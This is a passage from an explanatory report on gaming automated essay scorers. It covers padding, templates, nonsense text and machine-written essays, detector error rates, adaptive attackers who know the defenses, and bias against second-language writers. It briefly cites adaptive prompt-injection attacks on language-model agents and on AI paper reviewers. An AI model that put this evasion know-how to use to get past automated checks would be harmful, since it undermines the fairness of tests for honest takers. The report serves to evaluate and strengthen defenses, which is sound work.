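There is least evidence on how much a student could gain from the milder tricks that worry Perelman, padding and memorized vocabulary. Cahill and colleagues report that a 2014 study by ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. A coached student would probably use more than that, but much less than in BABEL essays, which are unnatural almost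 throughout. Neither the 2014 study nor the BABEL essays cover this middle range. Cahill and colleagues concede that essays with some nonsense among reasonable text would be harder to detect, but they doubt that these would fool the engine as successfully.

In 2020, according to the ETS rules that Perelman quotes, a trained rater and e-rater both scored each GRE essay. If the two scores agreed closely, the test taker received their average. If they did not, a second person scored the essay and the test taker received the average of the two human scores. If someone had submitted a BABEL essay and the human rater gave it 1 while e-rater gave it 5, e-rater's score would have been dropped, with or without a flag. A smaller error could still affect the result. If a student padded an honest essay that a person would give 3, and e-rater gave it 4, the student would receive 3.5, assuming one point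 counts as close agreement. That is half a point above the human score.

So Perelman is right that, on a test with a human rater, the detector guards against the kind of essay for which it is least needed. It is more useful where e-rater scores alone, as on a practice website, and Cahill and colleagues suggest reporting a zero for flagged essays there. They also agree with Perelman more than the tone of his article suggests. They describe the detector as a response to one strategy and call for features that measure meaning better.

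The remaining dispute is whether the engine is good enough to use in the meantime. High scores for BABEL text cannot settle this, because they are weak evidence of how accurately e-rater scores real essays. Perelman's other complaint is more relevant. Earlier ETS research had found that e-rater gave test takers from mainland China over half a point more than human raters did on one GRE task, and gave African Americans less than the raters did. He asks whether the 2016 version still did so. A flag for nonsense does not help answer that question, because the essays concerned are mostly ordinary.

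### How many flags are right

As with the attribution detector, most flags can be wrong when gaming is rare. If *p* is the share of essays that are gamed, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest essays that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

As an illustration, suppose 100,000 people take a test and 100 of them try to game it. The detector catches 90% of gamed essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones. It correctly flags 90 essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of 99,900, or about 500. Only about 15% of the flags are right. With the same detector and different amounts of gaming, the result changes completely:

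| Gamed essays in 100,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 450 | 95% |

Rates from real essays can replace some of these assumptions. ETS's flag for unusual essays marked 0.95% of essays, or 950 in 100,000. Even if 100 of those 100,000 essays were gamed and the flag caught 90 of them, fewer than one flag in ten would be right. Louis and Higgins's off-topic check, even after their improvements, caught 88% of off-topic essays and wrongly flagged 4.66% of learners answering short questions. If 100 essays in 100,000 were off-topic, it would flag about 4,700 people, 2% of them correctly.

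The BABEL detector flagged about 21 essays in 100,000. If 100 people also submitted BABEL text and the detector caught them all, 83% of the flags would be correct. But both sides of the dispute expect no one to submit BABEL text, in which case none of the flagged essays would have come from the generator.

It is hard to tell how common gaming is. The 0.47% of essays that ETS's human raters rejected include honest misunderstandings of the question. The share of responses that use templates could be much higher. Samant and colleagues report a labeling exercise in which 71% of 4,000 responses were labeled as containing templated text on the first reading. They do not explain how Pearson chose those responses, so the figure cannot be generalized to all test takers. Still, a template detector probably works under conditions closer to those at the bottom of the table than to those at the top.

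A spoken practice test at ETS shows the same effect. About 10% of the 6,000 recordings that Yoon and colleagues collected were unscorable, mostly because the recording had failed. With so many unscorable responses, a filter that caught 80% of them was correct in 83% of its flags. The researchers then added a rule for recordings that the speech recognition software had probably transcribed incorrectly. The filter then caught 90% of the unscorable responses, but only 66% of its flags were correct. It flagged 77 of the 1,775 responses that human raters had been able to score, or 4%.

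On a scale of 1 to 4, the machine's scores for those 77 flagged responses differed from the human scores by 0.83 on average, compared with 0.48 for unflagged responses. A flag can therefore point to an unreliable machine score even when the response is scorable. The same may be true of some honest essays that an essay filter flags.

### A human reader or an automatic zero

The harm a wrong flag does to an honest student depends on what happens to the essay next. If a person reads it and gives it the mark it deserves, the student loses only some time. If the program automatically gives it a zero, as Farag and colleagues' joint network does, the student loses the whole mark.

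In the ETS figures, essays flagged as unusual had an average final score of 2.65 out of 5 after human review. If these essays had automatically received zeros instead, about 950 in every 100,000 test takers would have lost an average of 2.65 points, enough for some to miss out on a university place.

Human review is also practical if few essays are flagged. In the illustration with 100 gamed essays, raters would have to read about 590 essays. Assuming three minutes per essay, that would take about 30 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to read all 100,000. This is a good use of raters' time even though 85% of the flags are wrong.

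An automatic zero can still be reasonable when a rule is rarely wrong. Texas gives one to essays of fewer than nine words, based on evidence about the engine and a judgment that such responses cannot meet the minimum requirements. Flags for unusual vocabulary or weak coherence need human review because, unlike a word count, they can be affected by a student's dialect, spelling or style.

When no rater is available, Yoon and colleagues say the program can either return a message that it could not process the response or give a score with a warning that the score is unreliable. For classroom use, Higgins and colleagues suggested the gentler option of asking students to confirm that they have submitted the right essay. This helps someone who pasted in the wrong file and takes an honest writer one click, but it will not stop a student who deliberately games the system.

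The consequence of a flag also affects how sensitive a detector should be. Samant and colleagues wanted few false positives because Pearson pairs its template detector with the automated scorer. In their experiment, the detector flagged a response only if its output was at least 0.8. A program that sends every flagged response to a trained rater could set a lower threshold and catch more templated responses. It would have to pay for the extra reading, but honest test takers would lose marks only if the rater also made a mistake.

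## Do the defenses hold when the writer knows about them?

Most of the experiments so far used essays that a program had damaged by a fixed rule that did not depend on the defense. But a student who hears that a test flags repeated paragraphs will stop repeating them and look for another trick. Such a student is an adaptive attacker, someone who knows about a defense and chooses text to get past it.

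Suppose researchers test a detector on 100 gamed essays: 45 shuffled essays, 45 pieces of computer-generated nonsense and ten essays padded with memorized passages. The detector catches 44 of the shuffled essays, all the nonsense and two of the padded essays, or 91% overall. Then a coaching school learns that padding usually works and teaches only that method. The same detector now catches only 20% of the school's gamed essays.

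If *p* is the share of each strategy in the test set and *c* the detector's catch rate for it, a fixed test of *K* strategies measures

*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*_K*c*_K

A writer who knows about the defenses can choose the strategy with the lowest *c* among those that still raise the score. Testing more strategies helps, but the average can still hide one that works. Kabra and colleagues' toolkit uses tricks they describe as popular among students bluffing in exams, but their program applies each trick by rule and never tries another when the first fails.

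### What a test taker can find out

Security researchers sort attackers by how much they know. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used three levels, and each has a rough equivalent in an essay test:

| Level | What the attacker knows about the detector | Rough equivalent in an essay test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Not even that it exists | A student trying a trick from a website |
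| Limited knowledge | Its type and how its developers trained it, but not its weights | A coaching school that has studied the published papers |
| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including its weights | Someone with a leaked copy |

Very few test takers could calculate a scorer's gradients, but they can learn a good deal about the scorer in other ways. Vendors' help pages describe flags for length, repetition and copied questions. Coaches collect reports from earlier test takers and pass on templates. Singla and colleagues announced that they would release their code and data so that others could test scorers, but people who want to game a scorer could use them too.

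A practice tool that returns scores is probably the most useful source of information, because a student can use it to compare tricks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in a guide to attacks on machine learning that recent methods can typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries and no access to its internal workings. One student with ten practice essays falls far short of that number, but a coaching school with 100 such students could reach it. Essay scores are less informative than the outputs that many of these methods use, because a whole number from 1 to 6 often stays the same after a small change to the essay.

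The web-security study *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines an attacker who resembles a well-coached test taker. This attacker knows how the defense works and what its decision rules are, but has no access to weights or gradients. The attacker can query the system for up to ten rounds, whereas a student gets only one attempt in the actual exam.

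A testing company could leave its detector out of the practice tool, so that students learn what raises the score but not what triggers a flag. This would slow them down, but the company would depend on a secret that thousands of test takers have a reason to discover. To avoid relying on secrecy, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defenses for Google's language model against attacks that took those defenses into account. It warns that testing with attacks that aren't adapted to the defenses can make a system appear safer than it is.

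### How security researchers learned to test defenses

Carlini and Wagner studied adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a neural network misidentifies them. They examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. One was a network retrained on manipulated images with an extra label for "manipulated", a method close to adversarial training for essay scorers.

On handwritten digits, this network recognized 98.5% of the manipulated images when the attack ignored the defense. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained network, the attack succeeded every time. The average change to an image had to increase by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26 on their measure of distance. Of the ten detectors, five added no protection against an attacker with perfect knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

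Where the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into one function and searched for an image that fooled both. For essays, the equivalent is a change in the writer's problem. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of text *x*, *d*(*x*) the detector's output and τ the threshold for a flag. Without a detector, the writer looks for a bad text with a high *s*(*x*). With one, the task is to

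maximize *s*(*x*) while keeping *d*(*x*) < τ

The detector rules out some texts, but a writer can still game the scorer as long as one bad text gets a high score and stays below the detector's threshold. A high catch rate on a sample of bad texts doesn't prove that no such text exists.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses for image classifiers came with some adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 of these defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them. In many cases the original researchers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense, without redesigning it for their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and often targeted only one or two parts of a complicated system, but no single attack would have worked on all 13. Tramèr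 and colleagues argue only that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the methods are worthless.

NIST repeated this advice in 2025, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites work in which Nasr and colleagues got past 12 defenses for language models, so the pattern extends well beyond images. Still, these results do not transfer directly to essay scoring. Many of the image attacks used gradients, and a program can change a pixel slightly but in an essay has to replace a whole word.

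Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated searches do, partly because text is hard to search. This is a reason to recruit human writers to attack an essay scorer. The paper also stresses that attacks on language models have no natural limit. An attacker who alters an image usually has to keep it looking the same, whereas a student can hand in any text.

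A successful attack is easier to define for essay scorers than for chatbots. Rando and colleagues describe how difficult it is to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, but an attack on an essay scorer has succeeded if the machine's score is clearly above the mark trained readers give the essay.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that attackers prefer simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had manipulated to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal attack. Students will probably also try the easiest methods first.

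### Twenty-three people try to fool a scorer

The closest experiment in essay scoring is a pilot that Singla and colleagues ran with a major language testing company in 2021. They paid 23 people to try to fool the company's scorers. Three were experts with more than 15 years in language testing and at least a master's degree. The other 20 were college graduates from the population that takes the company's tests. For reference, the researchers gave participants the study's own perturbation tests, which include shuffled essays, false statements, BABEL nonsense and inserted word strings.

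Some participants submitted nonsense like the BABEL generator's, repeated words or sentences, or used a second language. Others inserted the word strings, invented words, wrote ungrammatically or repeated part of the question.

Singla and colleagues report the results as recall and F1, which combines recall with precision. Precision follows approximately from the other two:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

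| Strategies | F1 | Recall | Calculated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most strategies, including nonsense, repetition, inserted strings and invented words | 0.89 | 0.92 | about 0.86 |
| Bad grammar and partial repetition of the question | 0.48 | 0.52 | about 0.45 |

The detectors missed nearly half of the attempts in the second row, and more than half of their flags for these strategies were wrong. The first row is encouraging for a testing program, because real writers have used the repetition trick successfully and the benchmark results did not cover it.

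The published list of strategies does not include shuffling sentences, although the participants had access to a shuffling test. The list may be incomplete, but the omission fits the suspicion that few people would choose this trick. Shuffling is the only trick that the joint network of Farag and colleagues was trained to detect.

Bad grammar and repetition of the essay question are hard to flag because honest writers produce both. Students often begin or end an essay with words from the question, and many teachers encourage it. Suppose 60% of gamed essays and 40% of honest ones repeat part of the question. If 100 of 10,000 essays are gamed, flagging any repetition would catch 60 of them and 3,960 honest essays. A rule could flag only long copied passages, but students could then copy a little less.

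The detectors had a similar problem with grammar. They easily caught bad grammar when the whole text was nonsense, but not when only a few sentences were faulty, as one would also expect from someone still learning the language. Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorer itself should deal with these cases, and leave the method to future work. This seems right, because if the scorer takes off suitable marks for bad grammar and gives no credit for copied words, there is no need to work out what the writer intended.

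The pilot is more realistic than a fixed test set because people chose the strategies, but it is much less clear that the participants were adaptive attackers. Their task was to fool the scorer, and Singla and colleagues do not state whether participants knew about the detectors, received any flags or could revise a failed attempt. If participants did not know about the detectors, the recall of 0.92 applies to zero-knowledge attackers. The perturbation tests may also have steered participants toward tricks that the detectors' developers had already considered.

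Several other details are missing, including the number of essays, how many were honest, and how much each trick raised the score. The score increases matter because catching a trick that would have failed anyway is of little use.

No one appears to have published a test of an essay scorer's defense against attackers who know about it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which tests language models that rate other texts, also leaves such attackers to future research. The closest evidence is from AI reviewers of scientific papers. In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that a detector for manipulated papers worked well against simple attacks on these reviewers but much less well against attacks designed to evade it.

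### What each defense depends on

Without such an evaluation, one can still ask what has to be true of a gamed essay for each defense to work:

| Defense | Condition |
|---|---|
| Joint scorer and coherence model | The gaming breaks the links between neighboring sentences in much of the essay |
| Adversarial training with fixed rules | The gaming resembles the damage in the training data |
| Attribution detector | The inserted words earn an unusual pattern of credit |
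| Perplexity detector | The language is unusual |
| Checks for length, repetition and copying | The text exceeds a fixed limit |
| BABEL detector | The text has the vocabulary and grammar of one program's output |
| Template detector | The testing company already has the template on its list |

A writer may avoid some of these conditions without knowing about the defense. For example, memorizing whole passages is a normal way to prepare for a test, and such passages can get past both the joint network and the perplexity detector.

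The training procedure in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* has a related limit. Its coherence network sees newly shuffled essays in every pass through the training data, so it cannot simply memorize a fixed set of bad essays. But shuffling is the only method used to create these bad essays, and the test essays are made the same way.

In security research, adversarial training usually means something more demanding. Developers search for the attacks that work best against the current version of the model, train on them, and search again. If *f* is the model, *L* the error and *A*(*x*) the set of attacks that the developers allow for text *x*, the aim is to minimize the average of

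max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*′) over all *x*′ in *A*(*x*)

where *y*′ is the right score for the attack text. With a fixed rule, there is no maximum, only the error on whatever text the rule produced. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defenses that have proved resilient, but adds that it is expensive and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary data. Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained against a weak attack do not resist stronger ones. Essay scorers trained on shuffled or off-topic text have had only the simpler version, so the good reputation of the method in security research says little about them.

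To apply the full method to essays, developers would need a way to find texts that game the scorer well, and a correct mark for each one. Human writers could supply the texts and trained raters could mark them, but this would cost far more than shuffling sentences.

The attribution detector protects against an attack that few students could carry out. All the strings in its test came from a search that was not designed to evade the detector. Someone with access to both models could search for strings that raise the score and have normal attributions, much as Carlini and Wagner did with images, but it is unknown whether such strings exist.

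Simple limits are the easiest to discover, especially if a practice tool displays its flags. They can still be useful, because a student who can no longer repeat a paragraph has to find or write another one, which takes more effort. The template detector depends mainly on how quickly the company obtains a copy of each template, since the template works until then.

Random checks by human readers, like the 10% sample in Texas, do not depend on these conditions, because knowing about the checks does not help a student avoid them. A single student's essay has a 90% chance of not being read. But if 20 students use the same trick, the chance that readers see none of their essays is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and for 50 students it is about 0.5%. Random checks therefore protect much better against a popular trick than against one student, provided the readers recognize the trick and the company acts on what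 they find.

### Making gaming as laborious as writing well

A defense can be useful even if someone can get past it. If the easiest way to fool the scorer takes as much work as learning to write a good essay, most students have no reason to try. The joint network of Farag and colleagues therefore has some value, since it makes listing memorized sentences in random order risky.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) takes a similar approach to security in general. It reviews supposedly real-world attacks and assesses whether they would achieve anything a real attacker wants, and which protection would save the most time and money. For essays, this would mean putting less effort into defending against attacks that need the scorer's gradients and more into defending against repetition, padding and templates.

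The penalty also affects whether gaming is worthwhile. Suppose an honest essay would earn *h* points, a successful trick adds *g* points, and the chance of getting caught is *c*. If a caught essay gets a zero, gaming raises the average result only when

(1 − *c*)(*h* + *g*) > *h*, or *c* < *g* / (*h* + *g*)

If a caught essay scores zero, a student who could turn a 3 into a 4 by gaming the scorer would lower their expected score when the detector catches more than 1/4 of attempts, so even a 30% detection rate would be high enough. If a human reader instead gives the caught essay the 3 points it deserves, the student loses nothing by trying. Human review therefore protects honest writers but removes the deterrent. A testing program could keep both the protection and the deterrent by penalizing students only after a person confirms the gaming, though that is difficult for padding and memorized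 phrases, which may not break any rule.

The main objection to the effort argument is that students can share the work. Suppose a coaching school spends *F* hours developing a template, *n* students use it, and each needs *m* hours to memorize it. The work per student is

*F*/*n* + *m*

If a template takes 200 hours to develop and five hours to memorize, and 1,000 students use it, the work comes to 5.2 hours per student. A learner may need hundreds of hours to improve enough to earn the same mark honestly. If the testing company finds the template after only 20 students have used it, the work rises to 15 hours per student, which is still far less than learning to write better takes. The company would have to find templates sooner, or make the scorer give them less credit, for effort alone to discourage their use.

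The comparison also depends on the student. A fluent writer may find it harder to memorize a template and adapt it to the question than to answer honestly. For someone with limited English who needs a certain mark for a visa, the template may be the only realistic way to reach that mark in time, and this is the student whose score it is most important to get right. Help from a language model could reduce the work further.

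The effort argument is sound in principle, but no one appears to have measured how much effort it takes to fool a defended essay scorer. Carlini and Wagner reported a rough equivalent for images, the amount an image must be changed, and the defense they examined raised it by only about 10%. An essay study would have to measure hours of preparation, which can't be done with automatically shuffled essays.

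### What an adequate test would include

An adequate test would specify what the attackers know. Participants should receive a plain description of the scorer, every detector and what happens when an essay is flagged, along with examples of flagged essays. They would not need weights or gradients. Comparing them with a second group that lacks this information would show how much the protection depends on secrecy.

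The participants should come from the population that takes the test and include some experienced coaches. Singla and colleagues paid people for their time, but a bonus for each successful attempt would better imitate the pressure of a real examination. Participants also need to learn from failure, so they could submit an essay, receive its score and any flag, and revise it, for perhaps ten rounds. Some should work alone and others share their findings, since a coaching school can pool results from many students. All participants would then write a final essay on a new question under examination conditions.

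Trained raters should mark the final essays without knowing the machine's score or the writer's purpose. An attempt succeeds if no detector flags the essay and the machine's score exceeds the raters' average by a margin fixed in advance, such as one point. Without the comparison to the raters' average, a participant who simply wrote a better essay would count as having defeated the defense. Each participant should also write an honest essay for comparison, because the machine sometimes scores honest essays too high as well.

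The researchers would measure the added effort by having a comparable group attack the same scorer without its defenses and recording how long both groups took. If a successful attack takes four hours without the defenses and five with them, the defenses have achieved little, however many shuffled essays they catch.

The test also needs a large number of honest essays, including many by weak writers and second-language learners. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticizes most security evaluations in its field for omitting false positives, and calls a defense that stops 95% of attacks impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behavior. Researchers should report both rates at the same threshold, separately for each strategy and each group of writers, because an overall average could hide a failure like the one with bad grammar in Singla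 and colleagues' pilot.

The number of attackers limits what a good result can prove. If 20 people each make one final attempt and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 people with no successes. A smaller test is still worthwhile, because one successful participant can reveal a trick that others could copy.

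The developers would then repair the weaknesses the participants found, and a new group would attack the repaired system. The new participants should know about the repairs, because future test takers eventually will. Retesting the system only on the old essays would be another fixed test.

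## What happens when the writer uses a language model?

A language model can answer an essay question in fluent, well-ordered sentences. Most of the defenses described so far look for disorder, strange wording or a missing connection to the question, so a machine-written essay gives them little to detect.

The joint network of Farag and colleagues might give a machine-written essay a score of 0.85 and a coherence score of 0.82, and the gap of 0.03 is too small to trigger a flag. Such an essay doesn't resemble the damaged texts used in adversarial training. It contains no inserted strings for the attribution detector to find, and it lacks the BABEL generator's bizarre vocabulary. Off-topic checks accept it because it uses the question's key words. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* did detect essays by GPT models, but those essays were off-topic.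 These predictions are based on how the defenses work, as no one appears to have tested the joint network, or the detectors of Singla and colleagues, on machine-written essays that answer the assigned question.

### Why a perplexity check may miss machine-written text

Language models tend to choose words that are probable in context, so their text usually has low perplexity. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 100 essays each on two GRE questions and measured the essays' perplexity with GPT-2. It was much lower than that of essays people wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The newest models, from mid-2024, came slightly closer to the human level than the older ones.

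A rule that flags only high perplexity would therefore pass nearly all of these essays. The isolation forest of Singla and colleagues can also flag unusually low values, but whether it would here depends on the honest essays. All its cut-offs lie within their range of perplexities, so it treats anything below that range like the lowest honest essay. Suppose the honest essays' perplexities range from 20 to 150, with many between 20 and 40 and few above 100. The essay at 20 has close neighbors, so the forest accepts it and would also accept a machine-written essay at 12. It would flag the machine-written essay only if the lowest honest essays were isolated. Perplexity cannot fall below 1 but has no upper limit, so honest essays probably do cluster at the low end. This is also inferred from the method, not measured.

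### Undeserved scores and false authorship

A machine-written essay can distort a test result in two ways. The scorer may overrate the text, or it may score the text accurately even though the student did not write it.

Zhong and colleagues measured the overscoring. They gave the essays to e-rater and to trained GRE raters, who did not know that machines had written any of them. Both used a scale from 0 to 6, and these are the average scores for four of the ten models:

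| Language model | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini (2024) | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater's average score was higher than the human raters' for essays from all ten models. Zhong and colleagues explain that e-rater's features were sufficient for human writing, but that machine-written essays combine almost faultless language with shallow content. E-rater is not a neural scorer, so a neural scorer might make different errors.

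Suppose a student would normally earn a 3 but hands in an average GPT-4o essay, which e-rater scores at 5.32. Of the 2.32 points gained, 0.65 come from overscoring and 1.67 from the quality of an essay that the student did not write. A better scorer could remove the 0.65 but not the 1.67, because its only input is the text. A coherence model has the same limitation, so a student who composes an essay and another who copies it word for word get the same coherence score.

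Human readers' suspicions about authorship sometimes affect their judgment of quality. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at a US master's program to rate essays for quality and to judge how likely each was to be machine-written. The officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they believed were machine-written. This held after the researchers adjusted for an automated measure of quality and for the result from GPTZero, a commercial detector. The officers' guesses were better than chance but not reliable. GPTZero classified only 67.8% of the essays they thought were probably machine-written the same way. An honest applicant whose style resembles a machine's could therefore lose marks without being accused of using one.

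### Detectors of machine-written essays

Testing companies have built separate detectors for machine-written answers. They usually train a classifier on human and machine-written answers to the test's own questions.

Zu, Fauss and Li (2025), in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, did this at ETS with 20 questions from an English test. Test takers have ten minutes to write at least 100 words on each. The researchers used 5,745 human essays from test centers and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 6,000 each. They added typing errors to about 3.5% of the machine's words, so that clean spelling would not give it away. They then trained RoBERTa on different combinations and tested it on 1,000 new essays from each source:

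| Training data | Human essays flagged | GPT-3.5 essays missed | GPT-4 essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Human and GPT-4 | 0.3% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Human and both models | 0.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Average of the first two detectors | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A detector trained on only one of the language models missed many essays by the other, but did not wrongly flag more human essays. Support vector machines that used e-rater's features and perplexity did worse, flagging 1.4% to 4.1% of the human essays and missing up to 52% of the essays by a model absent from their training data. Averaging the outputs of separate detectors lets a testing company add a detector for a new language model without retraining the old ones.

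GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and newer ones can be harder to recognize. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, studied essays by seven OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, on the same two GRE questions that Zhong and colleagues used. For each model he trained a detector on GPT-2's perplexity for the whole essay and for its sentences. He measured success by the chance that the detector rates a random machine-written essay as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing. Detectors trained on GPT-4 or one of four similar models also worked on essays by the others in that group, with values above 0.8 and often above 0.9. They generally failed on essays by GPT-5 and o4-mini, and the detectors for those two models did poorly on essays by the other five. A detector trained on essays from all seven models worked well on each.

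Hao recommends training on every available model, so a detector needs new data whenever a company releases a new model. His test also included only 100 human essays. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 3%. That estimate is too uncertain for an exam where nearly all test takers write their own essays.

### False accusations of second-language writers

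Low perplexity can also come from a limited vocabulary, which led detectors to misclassify human writing in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven public detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. They made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders from the ASAP collection, according to the account of the experiment in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

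Liang and colleagues then used ChatGPT to change only the wording of the essays. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised the share flagged from 5% to 57%. Enriching the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays lowered the share from 61% to 12%, even though a machine had now altered those essays. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that these results concern the detectors of 2023 and may not apply to current ones.

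Later results depend heavily on the detector. Jiang and colleagues at ETS, whose 2024 study Zu and colleagues summarize, trained detectors on 10,000 GRE essays by test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT. The best detector was almost 100% accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers, likely because its training data included many essays that second-language writers had written themselves. It could therefore learn that simple wording doesn't mean a machine wrote the essay.

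Detectors that have not been adapted to a test are much less predictable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) applied 13 of them to academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Corrections by human editors raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing, and the manuscripts are longer and more formal than test essays, but the range is too wide for either fact to explain.

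Essay length also matters. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference in false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Isley and colleagues studied essays of 250 to 500 words and found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often. But many English tests ask for fewer than 300 words, and Zu and colleagues, who studied such short essays, did not compare groups of writers.

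### Essays that are partly the student's own

Some students write a draft and ask a language model to improve the wording. Others have the model write the draft and then change some of it. The finished essays can look alike, although only the first group supplied the argument.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested whether commercial detectors can tell the difference. They took abstracts of academic articles from 2013 to 2015 and had a language model either polish each abstract or write a new one from the article:

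| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Abstract polished by the model | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract written by the model | 97% | 84% |

Both detectors detected that a machine had worked on the wording, but a flag could mean either light help or complete authorship. Software that rewrites machine text to hide its origin defeated both detectors almost completely. Karr and colleagues conclude that people who use machine help openly are currently more likely to be punished than people who conceal it. Results may differ for student essays, since published abstracts are dense and formal.

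Detection also becomes harder when a person edits a machine's draft. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes poor results when human and machine sentences alternate or when people have edited the machine's sentences. Hao knows of no generally applicable method for such mixed texts, but he describes a partial exception for tests with few questions. A testing company can have language models write about 200 essays on each question in advance, then search new responses for passages that overlap with them. This may work because a language model's essays on one question resemble each other more than human essays do, as Zu and colleagues measured. Light editing leaves some passages intact, so the search can still find them. Hao calls the results promising but gives no detection rate.

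A memorized essay is a harder case, because the student needs no device during the test. In the earlier example of the coaching school, a language model would cut the 200 hours spent developing a template to almost nothing, so a student working alone could have a private template and memorize it in five hours. Pearson's template list and random human checks offer little protection, because both work best against text that many students share. *AutoESD* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes an ETS system that uses similarity between texts to find responses that someone else prepared, with people reviewing the results. That system would also have little to compare a private template with.

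Such an essay may also score higher than it deserves if the template fits the question badly but the scorer rewards its polished language. A scorer that judged relevance better could correct that error. If the template fits well, authorship is the only remaining question.

### Writing under supervision

Testing programs can also restrict access to language models by supervising the test, which is why ETS considers machine-written essays mainly a problem for unsupervised assignments. A written promise is not enough. In the 2025 admissions round that Isley and colleagues studied, applicants had to declare that they had not used generative AI, yet GPTZero classified at least one essay as mainly machine-written for 56% of them. The true share may be higher, because such detectors are set to avoid false positives. No comparable figure exists for supervised tests, so it is unknown how much supervision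 reduces the use of language models.

Supervision is weaker when people take the test at home. The Duolingo English Test disables pasting, records the screen and the test taker, and has people review the recordings afterwards (Niu, Yancey and colleagues, 2024). A test taker can still read an answer from a second device and type it in.

Typing patterns can help detect this. People pause, go back and revise much more when composing an essay than when copying a text. In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the timing of each key press, the position of the cursor and whether the key added or deleted text. The network does not use the words themselves, so it cannot penalize writers for a limited vocabulary. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses, it caught 41% of copied ones, compared with 13% for the best model that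 used only summary figures such as average pause length.

All the copied responses in this experiment came from sessions where a text detector and video evidence had already exposed the cheating, so the network might catch fewer of the people who hide it better. It also wrongly flagged honest test takers from some regions more often than others. The reported figures imply rates of 2.8% for Eastern Asia and 0.23% for Northern America, a twelvefold difference, though Niu and colleagues describe the differences between regions as small.

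Duolingo has a human proctor review each flag, and the company tested how well this protects honest people. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, planted false copy-typing alerts in 170 sessions where neither the network nor the proctors had found anything wrong. Proctors rejected only half of the alerts. The company then told proctors not to uphold an alert unless the video showed suspicious behavior, and repeated the experiment with 170 other sessions:

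| False alerts rejected | Before the new instructions | After |
|---|---|---|
| All test takers | 50% | 71% |
| Western (American, Canadian, French) | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

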